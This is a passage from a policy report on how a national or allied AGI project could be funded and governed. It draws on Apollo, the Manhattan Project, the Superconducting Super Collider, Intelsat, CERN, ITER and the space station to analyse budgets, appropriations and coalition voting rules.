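| Average share of GDP | 0.2% ($70 billion) | 0.16% ($52 billion) |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% ($70 billion) | 2.2% ($154 billion) |

The Manhattan Project looks cheaper as a share of federal spending because the wartime government spent so much on everything else. A programme "on the scale of Apollo" could therefore cost anything from about $50 billion to $150 billion a year.

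Either amount is small next to what the largest technology companies invest. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own 2026 capital spending forecasts: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total of $720–740 billion is more than five times the $132 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, they spend an Apollo-sized annual budget about every eight weeks.

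For the government, however, $132 billion would be a huge increase in research spending. It spent an estimated $192.2 billion on all research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), and President Trump requested $181.4 billion for 2026. An AGI programme would either raise the 2025 total by more than two-thirds or take money from medicine, defence and other fields. Adding $132 billion would raise federal research spending from about 0.6% of GDP to about 1%. That is still below the 1964 level, which the Congressional Budget Office put at almost 2%.

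Comparing an agency's budget with the companies' total investment exaggerates how far behind the government would be. The companies' data centres also run search engines, social networks, online shops and cloud services, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Only part of the investment goes to training frontier models, and the companies don't publish enough detail to show how much. If it were 18%, the four companies together would be spending about $132 billion a year on training, and an agency with that budget would outspend any one of them.

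The comparison also makes the government's position look better than it is. A company can sell access to this year's model and use the revenue to build the next one. An agency that kept its systems secret would have no customers and would need new money from Congress every year. Capital spending also excludes most salaries, which are very high at frontier companies.

### What a national project could train

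*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that an American project with a budget of this kind could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations (2e29 FLOP) by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model when they wrote. Berg and Ho assume that the government starts the project and brings most private AI chips into it.

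Berg and Ho calculate the amount of computing in two ways. In the first, the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. They start from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip and assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. They also assume that the chips train one model for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, using less precise arithmetic that doubles the speed. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

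The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gives average hardware spending of about $230 billion a year. The United States would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The two methods give fairly similar results, but both depend on rapid improvement in the same kind of chip.

The $244 billion is 0.8% of GDP, which Berg and Ho give as NASA's share at the peak of Apollo. But that share includes NASA's other work, and Apollo alone reached 0.4%. With $132 billion a year, Berg and Ho's first method gives a little over 6 × 10²⁸ operations, about half as many as with $244 billion.

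The power supply is less certain. Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and run at 40% utilisation. Without those two assumptions, 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts. A power station of more than 3 gigawatts normally takes about five years to build, so they suggest using gas plants that companies already plan to open in 2027, with a total capacity of 8.8 gigawatts. They also suggest that the government could requisition electricity from existing plants under the Defense Production Act, but this seems unsound because the Act's general authority to requisition property lapsed in 1953.

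Berg and Ho say that they assume ample money and political support, and they do not predict that a national project will happen. They also name other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan might cause the government to start a project but also cut off its supply of chips. A sudden order for millions of chips would raise their price. Researchers also need time for smaller test runs before they risk a very large one. The calculation does not show that a model of this size would be AGI.

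Company spending since then makes the financial assumption look modest. In 2026 four companies planned to invest about three times what Berg and Ho's project would spend in a year, though not only in training. A national project would now contribute more by pooling scattered chips to work on one model than by adding money. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give it four to five times the computing power of the largest single developer, which is worth about a year of progress. But the chips belong to companies, and the government has no clear power to take them.

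Money doesn't always produce capacity on time, either. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists shortages of chips and energy, a loss of investor confidence, and strict regulation among the most likely reasons for growth to slow before the end of the decade. The report still projects that current trends in computing and investment will last until 2030, so private developers may reach this scale without a national project, though later.

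The 2027 date is no longer realistic for a government project. Berg and Ho's budget runs for three years, and only one of those years remains. A new agency that asked for money in the next regular budget would receive nothing before October 2027, even if Congress approved the full request on time.

### How Congress provides the money

Each agency first negotiates its plans with the White House budget office, and the president then sends Congress a combined budget request, which is due on the first Monday in February. For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the request arrived two months late, on April 3. Congress sets the amounts, and FABBS's *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) points out that a request only states the administration's priorities.

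The next step is authorisation, a law that creates or continues a programme and often names the most that Congress should spend on it, but doesn't provide any money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The president requested $3.9 billion and Congress provided $8.75 billion, less than half the authorised amount, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

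Congress divides its regular spending among twelve bills a year, nine of which contain research money, according to the Congressional Research Service. An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics describes as the main legal basis for taking on obligations, such as contracts and grants, that lead to payments. The Treasury may make those payments years later. An AGI agency could therefore commit $132 billion in its first year and have received few of its chips by the end of it.

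In most cases an agency has to repeat the process a year later. If Congress hasn't passed a bill by October 1, it usually passes a temporary measure called a continuing resolution, which keeps spending near the previous year's level. The National Science Foundation spent the first months of fiscal 2026 under such measures or, during a long government shutdown, with no new money. A continuing resolution normally bars agencies from starting new activities. It would hurt a new AGI agency far more than an old one, because the new agency would have no previous year's budget to continue.

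Congress can move faster with a supplemental appropriation, which it uses for wars and disasters. During the Second World War, it funded the Manhattan Project with little scrutiny. The project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times an early estimate of $148 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it "essentially a 'blank check'" without knowing the details. An AGI agency should not expect the same treatment in peacetime, when voters already worry about electricity prices and several committees want to oversee AI.

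### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a national AI programme today is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in a single platform, and to train AI models that help scientists form and test ideas. Officials had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, materials and biotechnology, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years, and the order does not mention building AGI.

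In December 2025, the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. These companies offer models, chips and expertise but keep their technology, so the mission depends on frontier developers instead of replacing them.

Before the order, Congress had already given the department $150 million for AI models in the budget reconciliation law of July 2025. FedScoop describes two later rounds of funding, an investment of $320 million announced in December and a call for proposals worth more than $293 million. These rounds do not add to the department's budget, because they distribute money that Congress has already provided.

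For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for several AI supercomputers, which would belong to a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The Department of Energy's *DOE FY 2027 Budget Brief* presents Genesis as a new investment, and Taxpayers for Common Sense count the office among those with an entirely new mission. But the same request would cut the department's Office of Science, which also supports Genesis, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The administration was mostly asking to move research money towards AI, since the new supercomputers and the Office of Science together would get only about $90 million more than the Office of Science had in 2026 if Congress accepted both proposals.

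The House Appropriations Committee rejected the cut and, on April 22, 2026, approved a bill that would raise the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. The figure is only a recommendation until both houses pass a bill and the president signs it. Even so, the committee's resistance suggests that an AGI agency would have trouble taking its budget from existing research programmes, because each has defenders in Congress.

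The full $1.2 billion is less than 1% of the cost of a $132 billion programme, and about what the four largest corporate investors spend every 14 hours. Genesis may well be useful to science, and it could give a later AGI agency secure sites and experienced staff. But Congress could not simply expand it into a frontier project, because that would mean multiplying the request by more than 100.

### Contracts that outlast a budget

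An agency that bought frontier computing would have to commit to purchases years ahead, but the Antideficiency Act generally forbids federal officials to commit money that Congress has not yet provided. The multiyear contracts that the USCC commissioners wanted would need an exception from Congress.

 

Under a one-year contract, the supplier bears the risk that Congress will stop funding the project. Suppose an agency wants to rent a data centre for five years at $6 billion a year, and the owner must spend $20 billion to build it. With only $6 billion guaranteed, the owner will refuse or charge far more. A five-year contract could require the agency to pay $15 billion if it cancels after the first year, with the fee falling each year after that. This guarantee lets the owner borrow and lowers the price, but if a new Congress ends the project after one year, taxpayers will have paid $21 billion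 for a year's use.

Congress gives up much of its control in return. The yearly vote lets members ask questions, attach conditions and stop a project they no longer trust, but a large cancellation charge makes a threat to stop less believable. Present law limits multiyear contracts for this reason. The Pentagon can normally sign one for up to five years, and only if it expects significant savings, stable funding and a stable design. Ships and aircraft can meet the design condition after years of development. AI chips change with every generation, so an AGI agency would need an exception or would have to contract for an amount of computing instead of a particular machine.

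Congress can also appropriate several years' money at once, as it did in the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for the chip industry over five years. The same law only authorised funding for the National Science Foundation, which then received less than the authorised amount. The Trump administration later used chip subsidies from the law to buy shares in Intel, a use that few members of Congress had in mind when they voted. Money for several years could let an AGI agency plan properly, but a president could also redirect that money with less interference from Congress.

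### Apollo's early peak

Apollo's budget began to fall well before the first moon landing, although the programme is usually cited as an example of steady national commitment. In May 1961, President Kennedy asked for a moon landing. Apollo's funding peaked in fiscal 1966 at $3.0 billion, out of $4.5 billion for all of NASA, according to the Congressional Research Service. By fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the landing, it had dropped by about a third, to $2.0 billion, and by fiscal 1971 it was $0.9 billion. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970. The programme cost $19.4 billion in total.

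Part of the decline in funding was normal, because engineers had designed and built most of the rockets and spacecraft by 1966, and flying them cost less. The war in Vietnam and new social programmes also competed for money, and the public was less enthusiastic than people now remember. The historian Roger Launius found that in polls for most of the 1960s, a majority doubted that Apollo was worth its cost. Apollo survived partly because Kennedy had set a goal and a deadline that anyone could understand, and partly because NASA had asked for enough money at the start. James Webb, who ran NASA, estimated the cost at about $20 billion, well above what his engineers had first suggested.

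An AGI programme would have trouble following Apollo's spending pattern. Developers have spent more on each generation of models, so costs might still be rising at the stage when Apollo's had begun to fall. If Congress cut the budget after an early success, companies would soon have better systems than the government.

Federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis may be a closer precedent for an AGI agency than Apollo. Unlike the bomb and the moon rocket, energy technology had to succeed in the market, and officials wanted it to be cheap, clean and secure all at once. Spending peaked at 0.1% of GDP. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support projects that industry would not finance, but it closed in 1986 after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support. An AGI agency would also have conflicting goals. And because industry is already willing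 to invest in AGI, members of Congress could more easily ask why taxpayers should pay for it.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider shows that a large project can end before it is finished. It was to be a particle accelerator in a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas. Physicists planned to use it to collide protons at about 20 times the energy of the best existing machine.

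When President Reagan approved the collider in January 1987, the Energy Department put its cost at $4.4 billion. The estimate rose to $5.9 billion in 1989, partly because officials began to include future inflation. It reached $8.25 billion in 1991, after physicists decided that the machine needed wider magnets and a more powerful injector. By 1993 it was over $10 billion. President Clinton then proposed extending construction by about three years, which would have lowered the annual cost but raised the total to around $11 billion.

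The House voted to end the project in June 1992, but the Senate restored its funding. The House voted against it again in June 1993, by 280 to 150, and in October rejected a compromise that would have kept construction going. Congress then told the department to spend that year's $640 million on closing the project down. By then, the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion, and contractors had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel.

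Supporters had promised that other countries would help, and the department's plan relied on about $1.7 billion from abroad. The only firm pledge of any size was $50 million from India. President George H. W. Bush asked Japan for a large contribution on a visit to Tokyo in January 1992, but the Japanese government agreed only to study the matter. Foreign governments had little reason to pay for a collider whose design and site the Americans had already chosen, and which they had promoted as a way to restore American leadership in physics. European states were also planning their own machine at CERN, the Large Hadron Collider.

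People who have studied the collider disagree about what ended it. The historian Michael Riordan, who wrote a history of the project with Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, blames its size. He argues it was more than American particle physicists could manage and a smaller machine would have been easier to finish. The rising estimates support him, but cost growth cannot be the whole explanation, because the Manhattan Project exceeded its early estimate by far more and was still completed. Congress knew about the collider's problems, and there was no war to justify continuing despite them.

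The physicist Steven Weinberg, who campaigned for the collider, emphasised local interests. About half the states had competed for the site, and their members of Congress had reason to support the project while their state could still win. After the department chose Texas in November 1988, most of those members lost that reason. Texas's influence declined when Bush left the White House and Senator Lloyd Bentsen left Congress for the Treasury.

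A third explanation is the federal deficit, which many new members had promised to reduce after the 1992 election. The end of the Cold War had also weakened the case for outdoing the Soviet Union in science. Some scientists in other fields feared that the collider would take their funding. Moore and Webre of the Congressional Budget Office examined whether such "megaprojects" crowd out smaller research programmes, at the request of the Senate Budget Committee.

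NASA's space station helps distinguish between these explanations. It was also over budget and cost more each year than the collider, yet the House kept it by a single vote on June 23, 1993, one day before voting against the collider. The same members faced the same deficit on both days, so the deficit can't explain the difference. The station had contractors in many more states, and Europe, Japan and Canada had signed agreements to take part. Because the vote was so close, those advantages may have saved the station, although a single comparison can't prove it.

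An AGI agency could spread its contracts across the country, as NASA did. That would win votes in Congress but might slow the work, since a frontier training run needs very large numbers of chips with fast connections between them. If Congress cancelled the programme, a company would probably buy or rent the unfinished data centre, whereas nobody had much use for the 15 miles of empty tunnel left by the Superconducting Super Collider. Congress would therefore lose less money by cancelling, but it might also cancel more readily. Foreign partners could make Congress hesitate to cancel, as they may have done for the space station, if they joined before the United States had chosen the site, design and leadership alone.

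## Agreeing on the terms of a coalition

Foreign partners could pay part of the cost of AGI, but they would want some control in return. A coalition of friendly states is the easiest case, but even its members would have to settle five questions:

- Who joins? A new member may bring money, researchers or factories that the chip industry depends on. It also adds a government that can object, and more people who can leak.
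- Who pays? Members can pay according to their national income or their expected use. They can also contribute in kind, which means in parts or services instead of cash.
- Who votes, and with what weight? If each state has one vote, the largest payers can lose to states that pay very little. If votes follow money, small members may have no influence at all.
- Where do the computers stand? The host government controls the police, the power supply and the courts, so it could seize the site.
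- Who gets the resulting models and profits? A share of the profits is worth much less to a defence ministry than a copy of the model.

Negotiators can trade the terms against each other. A state that accepts few votes may ask to host a data centre, and one that pays more than its share may want first use of the coalition's models.

### Many members or deep commitments

A coalition that demands a lot will attract few members. Suppose that four states would each pay up to $20 billion a year, three would each pay up to $5 billion, and three would each pay up to $1 billion. If every member must pay the same fee, a $20 billion fee would attract four states and raise $80 billion a year. A $5 billion fee would attract seven states but raise only $35 billion, and a $1 billion fee would attract all ten but raise only $10 billion.

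In a 2004 article, the political scientist Michael Gilligan argued that this trade-off depends on every member having to do the same thing. If each of the ten states pays what it is willing to pay, the coalition has ten members and $98 billion. The states paying $20 billion will then want more votes than the others, which is one reason for weighted voting.

But some commitments have to be the same for everyone. A ban on training frontier models outside the project would do little if some members were exempt. The same is true of security, because a spy needs only one careless member. An AGI coalition could be flexible about money, but it would still have to choose between having many members and having strict rules on training and secrecy.

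One solution is to start with a few committed states, which set the rules and admit others later. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued for this approach in 1998, since an agreement that starts with everyone tends to stay shallow. *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision*, by Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI" that would also start small. A growing group of companies and countries would begin with secure chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only later combine their work on more capable models. This order lets partners build trust before they share their most valuable secrets. Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to support for the idea is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments.

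The opposite approach is a worldwide agency. Future of Life Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* (2024) describes an early version, a partnership between leading companies and a coalition of the United States, the European Union and China. The United Nations and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, would jointly host it. Bullock's *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) develops the idea and names ten challenges. Four of them are matters for negotiators: international cooperation, representation and fairness, the centralisation of power, and security and information risks. Progress on one can make another worse. Representing more of the world makes the agency fairer but gives more governments access to its secrets, while restricting those secrets to a small group concentrates power. Bullock presents the agency as an idealised scenario, and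 no government has proposed terms for it.

### Forethought's proposal

The most detailed plan for a coalition of democracies is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It copies many of its terms from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

The plan starts with people in the United States persuading their government to open talks. Meanwhile, a few other democracies agree on a common position so that they have more bargaining power and can check the United States later. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four make equipment, materials or parts that the chip industry needs. Other states could then buy shares, and so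 could companies worth more than $1 trillion, but the companies would get no votes.

The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages as training runs became more expensive. Each founder would invest in proportion to its share.

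Members would have votes in proportion to their shares. A simple majority would settle most matters, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions would include which company builds the system, what limits to place on its values, when to release it, who may join the coalition and how to punish violations.

Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission. A country outside the project that respected this limit would be in good standing. It could buy access to some models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI.

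Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding state would have a kill switch for the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and divide the key among the nine founders so that six would have to agree to unlock the weights.

A method called Shamir's secret sharing can divide a key in this way. The key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder gets one other point on the curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five can learn nothing about it. However, a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and the host government could try to copy the weights at that moment. Protecting the weights therefore also depends on how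 secure the chips are.

The choice of founders would also cause trouble. To make China more likely to join later, the plan leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. France, home to Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI developers, is not a founder either. Both have much to offer, and French leaders would probably object if Germany had a founder's rights and France did not.

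Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote on the kill switches that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." It suggests a weaker version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The author also worries that such a project would decide slowly and concentrate power, and has become less sure that an international project is desirable at all, partly because the author increasingly expects companies to solve the alignment problem for ordinary commercial reasons. The author has no current plans to continue the work.

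### What a majority share leaves for the others

If a coalition decides by simple majority, a member with just over half of the votes controls every decision. Suppose five states share 100 votes: 52 for A, 15 for B, 12 for C, 11 for D and 10 for E. A can pass any proposal alone, and the other four can't pass anything even if they all agree.

Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs 67 votes. A can still veto any proposal, since the others have only 48 votes together, but to pass one it now needs the support of B or of any two of C, D and E.

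Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way of measuring this kind of power in 1954. If members declare their support one at a time, five members can do so in 120 possible orders. A member's power is the share of all possible orders in which its support turns a losing proposal into a winning one.

| Member | Votes | Power under a simple majority | Power under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
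| A | 52 | 100% | 65% |
| B | 15 | 0% | 15% |
| C | 12 | 0% | 6.7% |
| D | 11 | 0% | 6.7% |
| E | 10 | 0% | 6.7% |

C pays more than E but has no more voting power, so a state negotiating its share should look at which combinations of members can win a vote, not just at its percentage. The list of decisions that need a two-thirds majority matters even more, because the smaller members have no power over any other decisions.

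Countries can gain from joining a coalition. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and earns $150 billion. Country B pays $15 billion, receives $22.5 billion and has some influence over major decisions. If B stays out and country A builds the system anyway, B has to buy access on A's terms and has no vote.

A's reason to join is less obvious, because it would earn a profit of $26 billion in the coalition but $50 billion alone. On these figures, A should share the project only if it can't raise the full $100 billion, if its partners have something it needs, or if it fears that the project will fail, which would cost it $52 billion in the coalition and $100 billion alone. American companies have shown that they can raise very large sums, so the allies' money may be the least persuasive part of their offer.

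Under Forethought's figures, the United States could meet the two-thirds voting test alone if companies bought enough shares. The United States and the eight other founders would together have 67% of the votes, barely more than two-thirds. If one of the eight disagreed, the United States would probably need votes from later members, which gives every founder some influence. But companies cannot vote, so if they bought the whole 23% of shares open to them and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. The other founders' only protection would then be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. Intelsat's founders avoided this problem by requiring a fixed percentage of votes on top of the American share.

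### Four earlier projects

Several groups of states have shared expensive technology before, and they answered the five questions in different ways.

| Project | Members | Payment | Votes | Site | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat (1964 terms) | The United States and allies, then many others | Capital from each member, and charges for use | By use of the system | Satellites in orbit, with ground stations that members could own | Satellite service, profits and technical data |
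| CERN | 25 states, most of them European | By national income | One per state | The French-Swiss border | Published research |
| ITER | The EU and six other members | Mostly in kind | Unanimity on the main questions | Southern France | Shared technical knowledge |
| International Space Station | The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and European states | Mostly in kind | Consensus, with the United States deciding most deadlocks | In orbit | Research time, largely by contribution |

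#### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. It invited other states to join, mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was not good enough, so they negotiated as a bloc instead.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the resulting bargain. The United States started with about 60% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed the support of partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to persuade at least one European state. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the requirement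 dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. If Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States, Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The allies also got technical information and a share of the profits. Each ally's companies could win contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if they matched competitors on price and quality. COMSAT, a private American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

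The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans gave up influence in 1964 in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American share of the votes could not exceed 40%, COMSAT had to hand over management, and members could set up separate regional systems.

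Forethought would use the same sequence for AGI, but the promise to renegotiate might be worth much less. Its draft treaty allows the permanent terms to be delayed until five years after the project builds AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might have a bigger lead than ever. Forethought accepts that the Americans would be less willing to trade away later influence if they expected their dominance to grow. Allies who want a real renegotiation should insist that it happen before the project reaches AGI.

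#### CERN

CERN shows that states can share a laboratory without a dominant member. Twelve countries founded it, and it now has 25 members, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Each has one vote in the council that runs the laboratory, under the treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1960). On CERN's official scale for 2026, Germany pays 20.4% of the members' contributions, France 13.0% and Estonia less than 0.2%.

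The large contributors have some protection. CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) notes that the finance committee could recommend that year's scale of payments only with the support of two-thirds of the members, together providing at least 51% of the money. The *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* also gives members the flexibility that Gilligan had in mind, by letting them choose which programmes to join as long as they take part in at least one basic programme.

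A treaty formula works well for a steady budget, but CERN now wants much more money than its members normally pay. Physicists have proposed the Future Circular Collider, whose tunnel would be more than three times as long as the present collider's. Its first phase would cost 15 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion). Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* reports that member states would pay half. CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, hopes for €3 billion from the European Union, and private donors have promised €860 million. That would leave about 4 billion francs still to be found.

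Germany supports the collider in principle but objects to using the EU's long-term budget for it. The British government wants to cut its spending on particle physics by 30%. If CERN cannot raise the money, it could build a version that costs about 15% less. CERN (2026) announced that in May 2026 its council named the collider as its preferred next project and asked managers for a realistic funding plan, so that members can decide by 2028. Thomson has been visiting European capitals to win support while governments also face the costs of rearmament and an energy crisis, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026).

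Germany can't outvote CERN's other members, but it can make the project unaffordable by refusing extra money. One vote per state therefore gives small members less power over new spending than it appears to. An AGI project would face this problem on a far greater scale. CERN's members together contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.6 billion) a year, and a national AGI programme on the scale of Apollo's peak year would cost more than 80 times that.

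#### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion can produce useful amounts of energy. Its members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Their hardest argument was over where to build it. By the end of 2003 the choice was between Cadarache in France, which the EU, Russia and China supported, and Rokkasho in Japan, which the United States and South Korea preferred.

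Japan gave up its bid to host in June 2005 in return for concessions. It got a fifth of the staff posts, more contracts than its payments would have earned, and European support for a Japanese director-general. Europe also agreed to help pay for related research facilities in Japan. As host, the EU had to pay 5/11 of the construction costs, while each of the other members paid 1/11.

ITER's members provide about 90% of their contributions in kind. This is politically attractive because the money goes to companies at home, which learn how to make the parts, but it is also expensive. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the magnets, although fewer factories could have done the work. Each member places its own contracts, so the managers in France have limited power over the suppliers.

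In 2006 ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to start the reactor in 2016. By 2010 the estimate had risen to around €15 billion. In 2024 managers proposed a schedule that would delay the start of research to 2034 and add another €5 billion. Technical problems and the pandemic caused some of the delay, so the division of work is only part of the explanation. National budgets also caused trouble. For 2008, the U.S. Congress provided less than $11 million of the $160 million the president had requested for ITER.

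In-kind contributions might suit an AGI coalition better in one way, because the Netherlands could supply chipmaking machines and Japan materials that their companies already make, so nobody would have to build duplicate factories. But if every member insisted on having a data centre or writing part of the software, the project would probably fall behind companies that can put each part wherever it works best.

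France, Germany and Spain have abandoned their joint fighter aircraft after disagreements about leadership and the division of work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026). They are close allies with a strong reason to rearm, but they still couldn't agree on these terms. Agreeing on who leads is especially hard when two partners each have an industry that could do the job.

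#### The International Space Station

A 1988 agreement with Canada, Japan and European states gave the United States overall management of the space station, and a 1998 agreement that added Russia kept this arrangement. The partners try to reach consensus, but NASA can decide most questions if they cannot agree.

The smaller partners accepted this because they kept rights of their own. Europe and Japan each built a laboratory and kept 51% of its research space. NASA got most of the rest in return for transport, power and other services. A majority partner therefore has no right to the whole of another partner's laboratory, regardless of how the partners vote.

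The Clinton administration brought Russia into the International Space Station program after 1993. Russia had long experience of space stations, and American officials wanted to keep its rocket engineers from selling their skills to hostile states. But Russia was short of money and delivered an essential living module about two years late. After NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011, only Russian spacecraft could carry crews to the station until 2020, and the price of a seat eventually rose to about $90 million.

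That dependence also held the partnership together. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN decided to end its cooperation with Russia, while the space station's partners continued to work together. The Russian section helps keep the station in orbit, and the American section supplies much of the power. Allies in an AGI project would want to be as hard to replace, but American officials who remember paying for seats on Russian spacecraft have good reason to resist that arrangement.

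### How AGI differs

None of the four projects promised a decisive military advantage, so Britain's part in the Manhattan Project is a better precedent in that respect. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, British scientists joined the American work, and neither country was to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. By 1946 the United States had the bomb and needed Britain much less. The Atomic Energy Act of that year ended most of the cooperation, and few members of Congress knew about the secret agreement when they voted for the act. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, tested its own bomb in 1952 and regained close cooperation only in 1958, after it had tested a hydrogen bomb.

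Britain had an experienced ally, a signed promise and a formal veto, but none of these protected it. The case is strong evidence that partners in an AGI project should receive their share of computers, trained staff and copies of models during the work, instead of relying on a promise about what happens afterwards. An open treaty would also be safer than a secret agreement, because Congress would at least know if a law it was considering would break the treaty.

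The need for secrecy makes it harder to agree on terms. CERN publishes its results, so admitting a new member poses little security risk, but an AGI project would have to protect model weights and research methods from foreign intelligence services. American arms-export rules made it difficult even for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. Forethought thinks limiting membership to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries would avoid most of these problems, though this would exclude the Dutch and Japanese chip industries. The United States relaxed its arms-export rules for Britain and Australia in 2024, after the two allies had wanted this for years, but the change does not cover some of the most sensitive technology.

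The remaining difference is that the leader may not need partners at all. The allies, however, are in some ways stronger than they were in the 1960s. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold such equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI or build a competitor, as European countries did with Airbus. It admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close.

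The threats have weaknesses even then. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate, and most of the countries concerned depend on American military protection. A refusal to supply new machines would also take time to have an effect, because chip factories could keep using the ones they have. Once the United States has enough chips to build AGI, the threat gives allies almost no leverage. Allies therefore have the most bargaining power early on, when their governments are least convinced that AGI is coming.

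Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a way to avoid much of this bargaining. Investors from many countries would own shares in AGI companies, and governments would regulate the companies. Bostrom describes this arrangement as basically the status quo and offers it tentatively, for comparison. It would spread the profits more easily than a treaty could. But an Australian pension fund with shares in an American company can't stop the US government from using the company's model, so the proposal does little for states whose main fear is American power.

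### What allies and middle powers have said

The United States has mostly offered its allies a chance to buy American technology, which gives them access to AI models but no vote on how companies build them. *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan and the Need for Governance* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes how the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exports of the "full AI technology stack" (chips, models, software and standards) while denying advanced computing to adversaries.

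Some governments have accepted that position. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a very large data centre campus with American partners and chips. In December 2025 Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain were among the states that signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI. The declaration is a political statement and does not give its signatories a share in any American model.

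Others have worried more about dependence. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for Europe to rely less on foreign technology. In January 2026, soon after President Trump had threatened tariffs on European allies over Greenland, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together. On AI, he said Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud companies).

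Britain has tried to stay close to Washington. The two countries signed a technology agreement that covered AI in September 2025, but American officials suspended work on it in December because of disputes over other trade issues. An AGI treaty would be much harder to suspend, but the episode gives allies a reason to want computers on their own territory.

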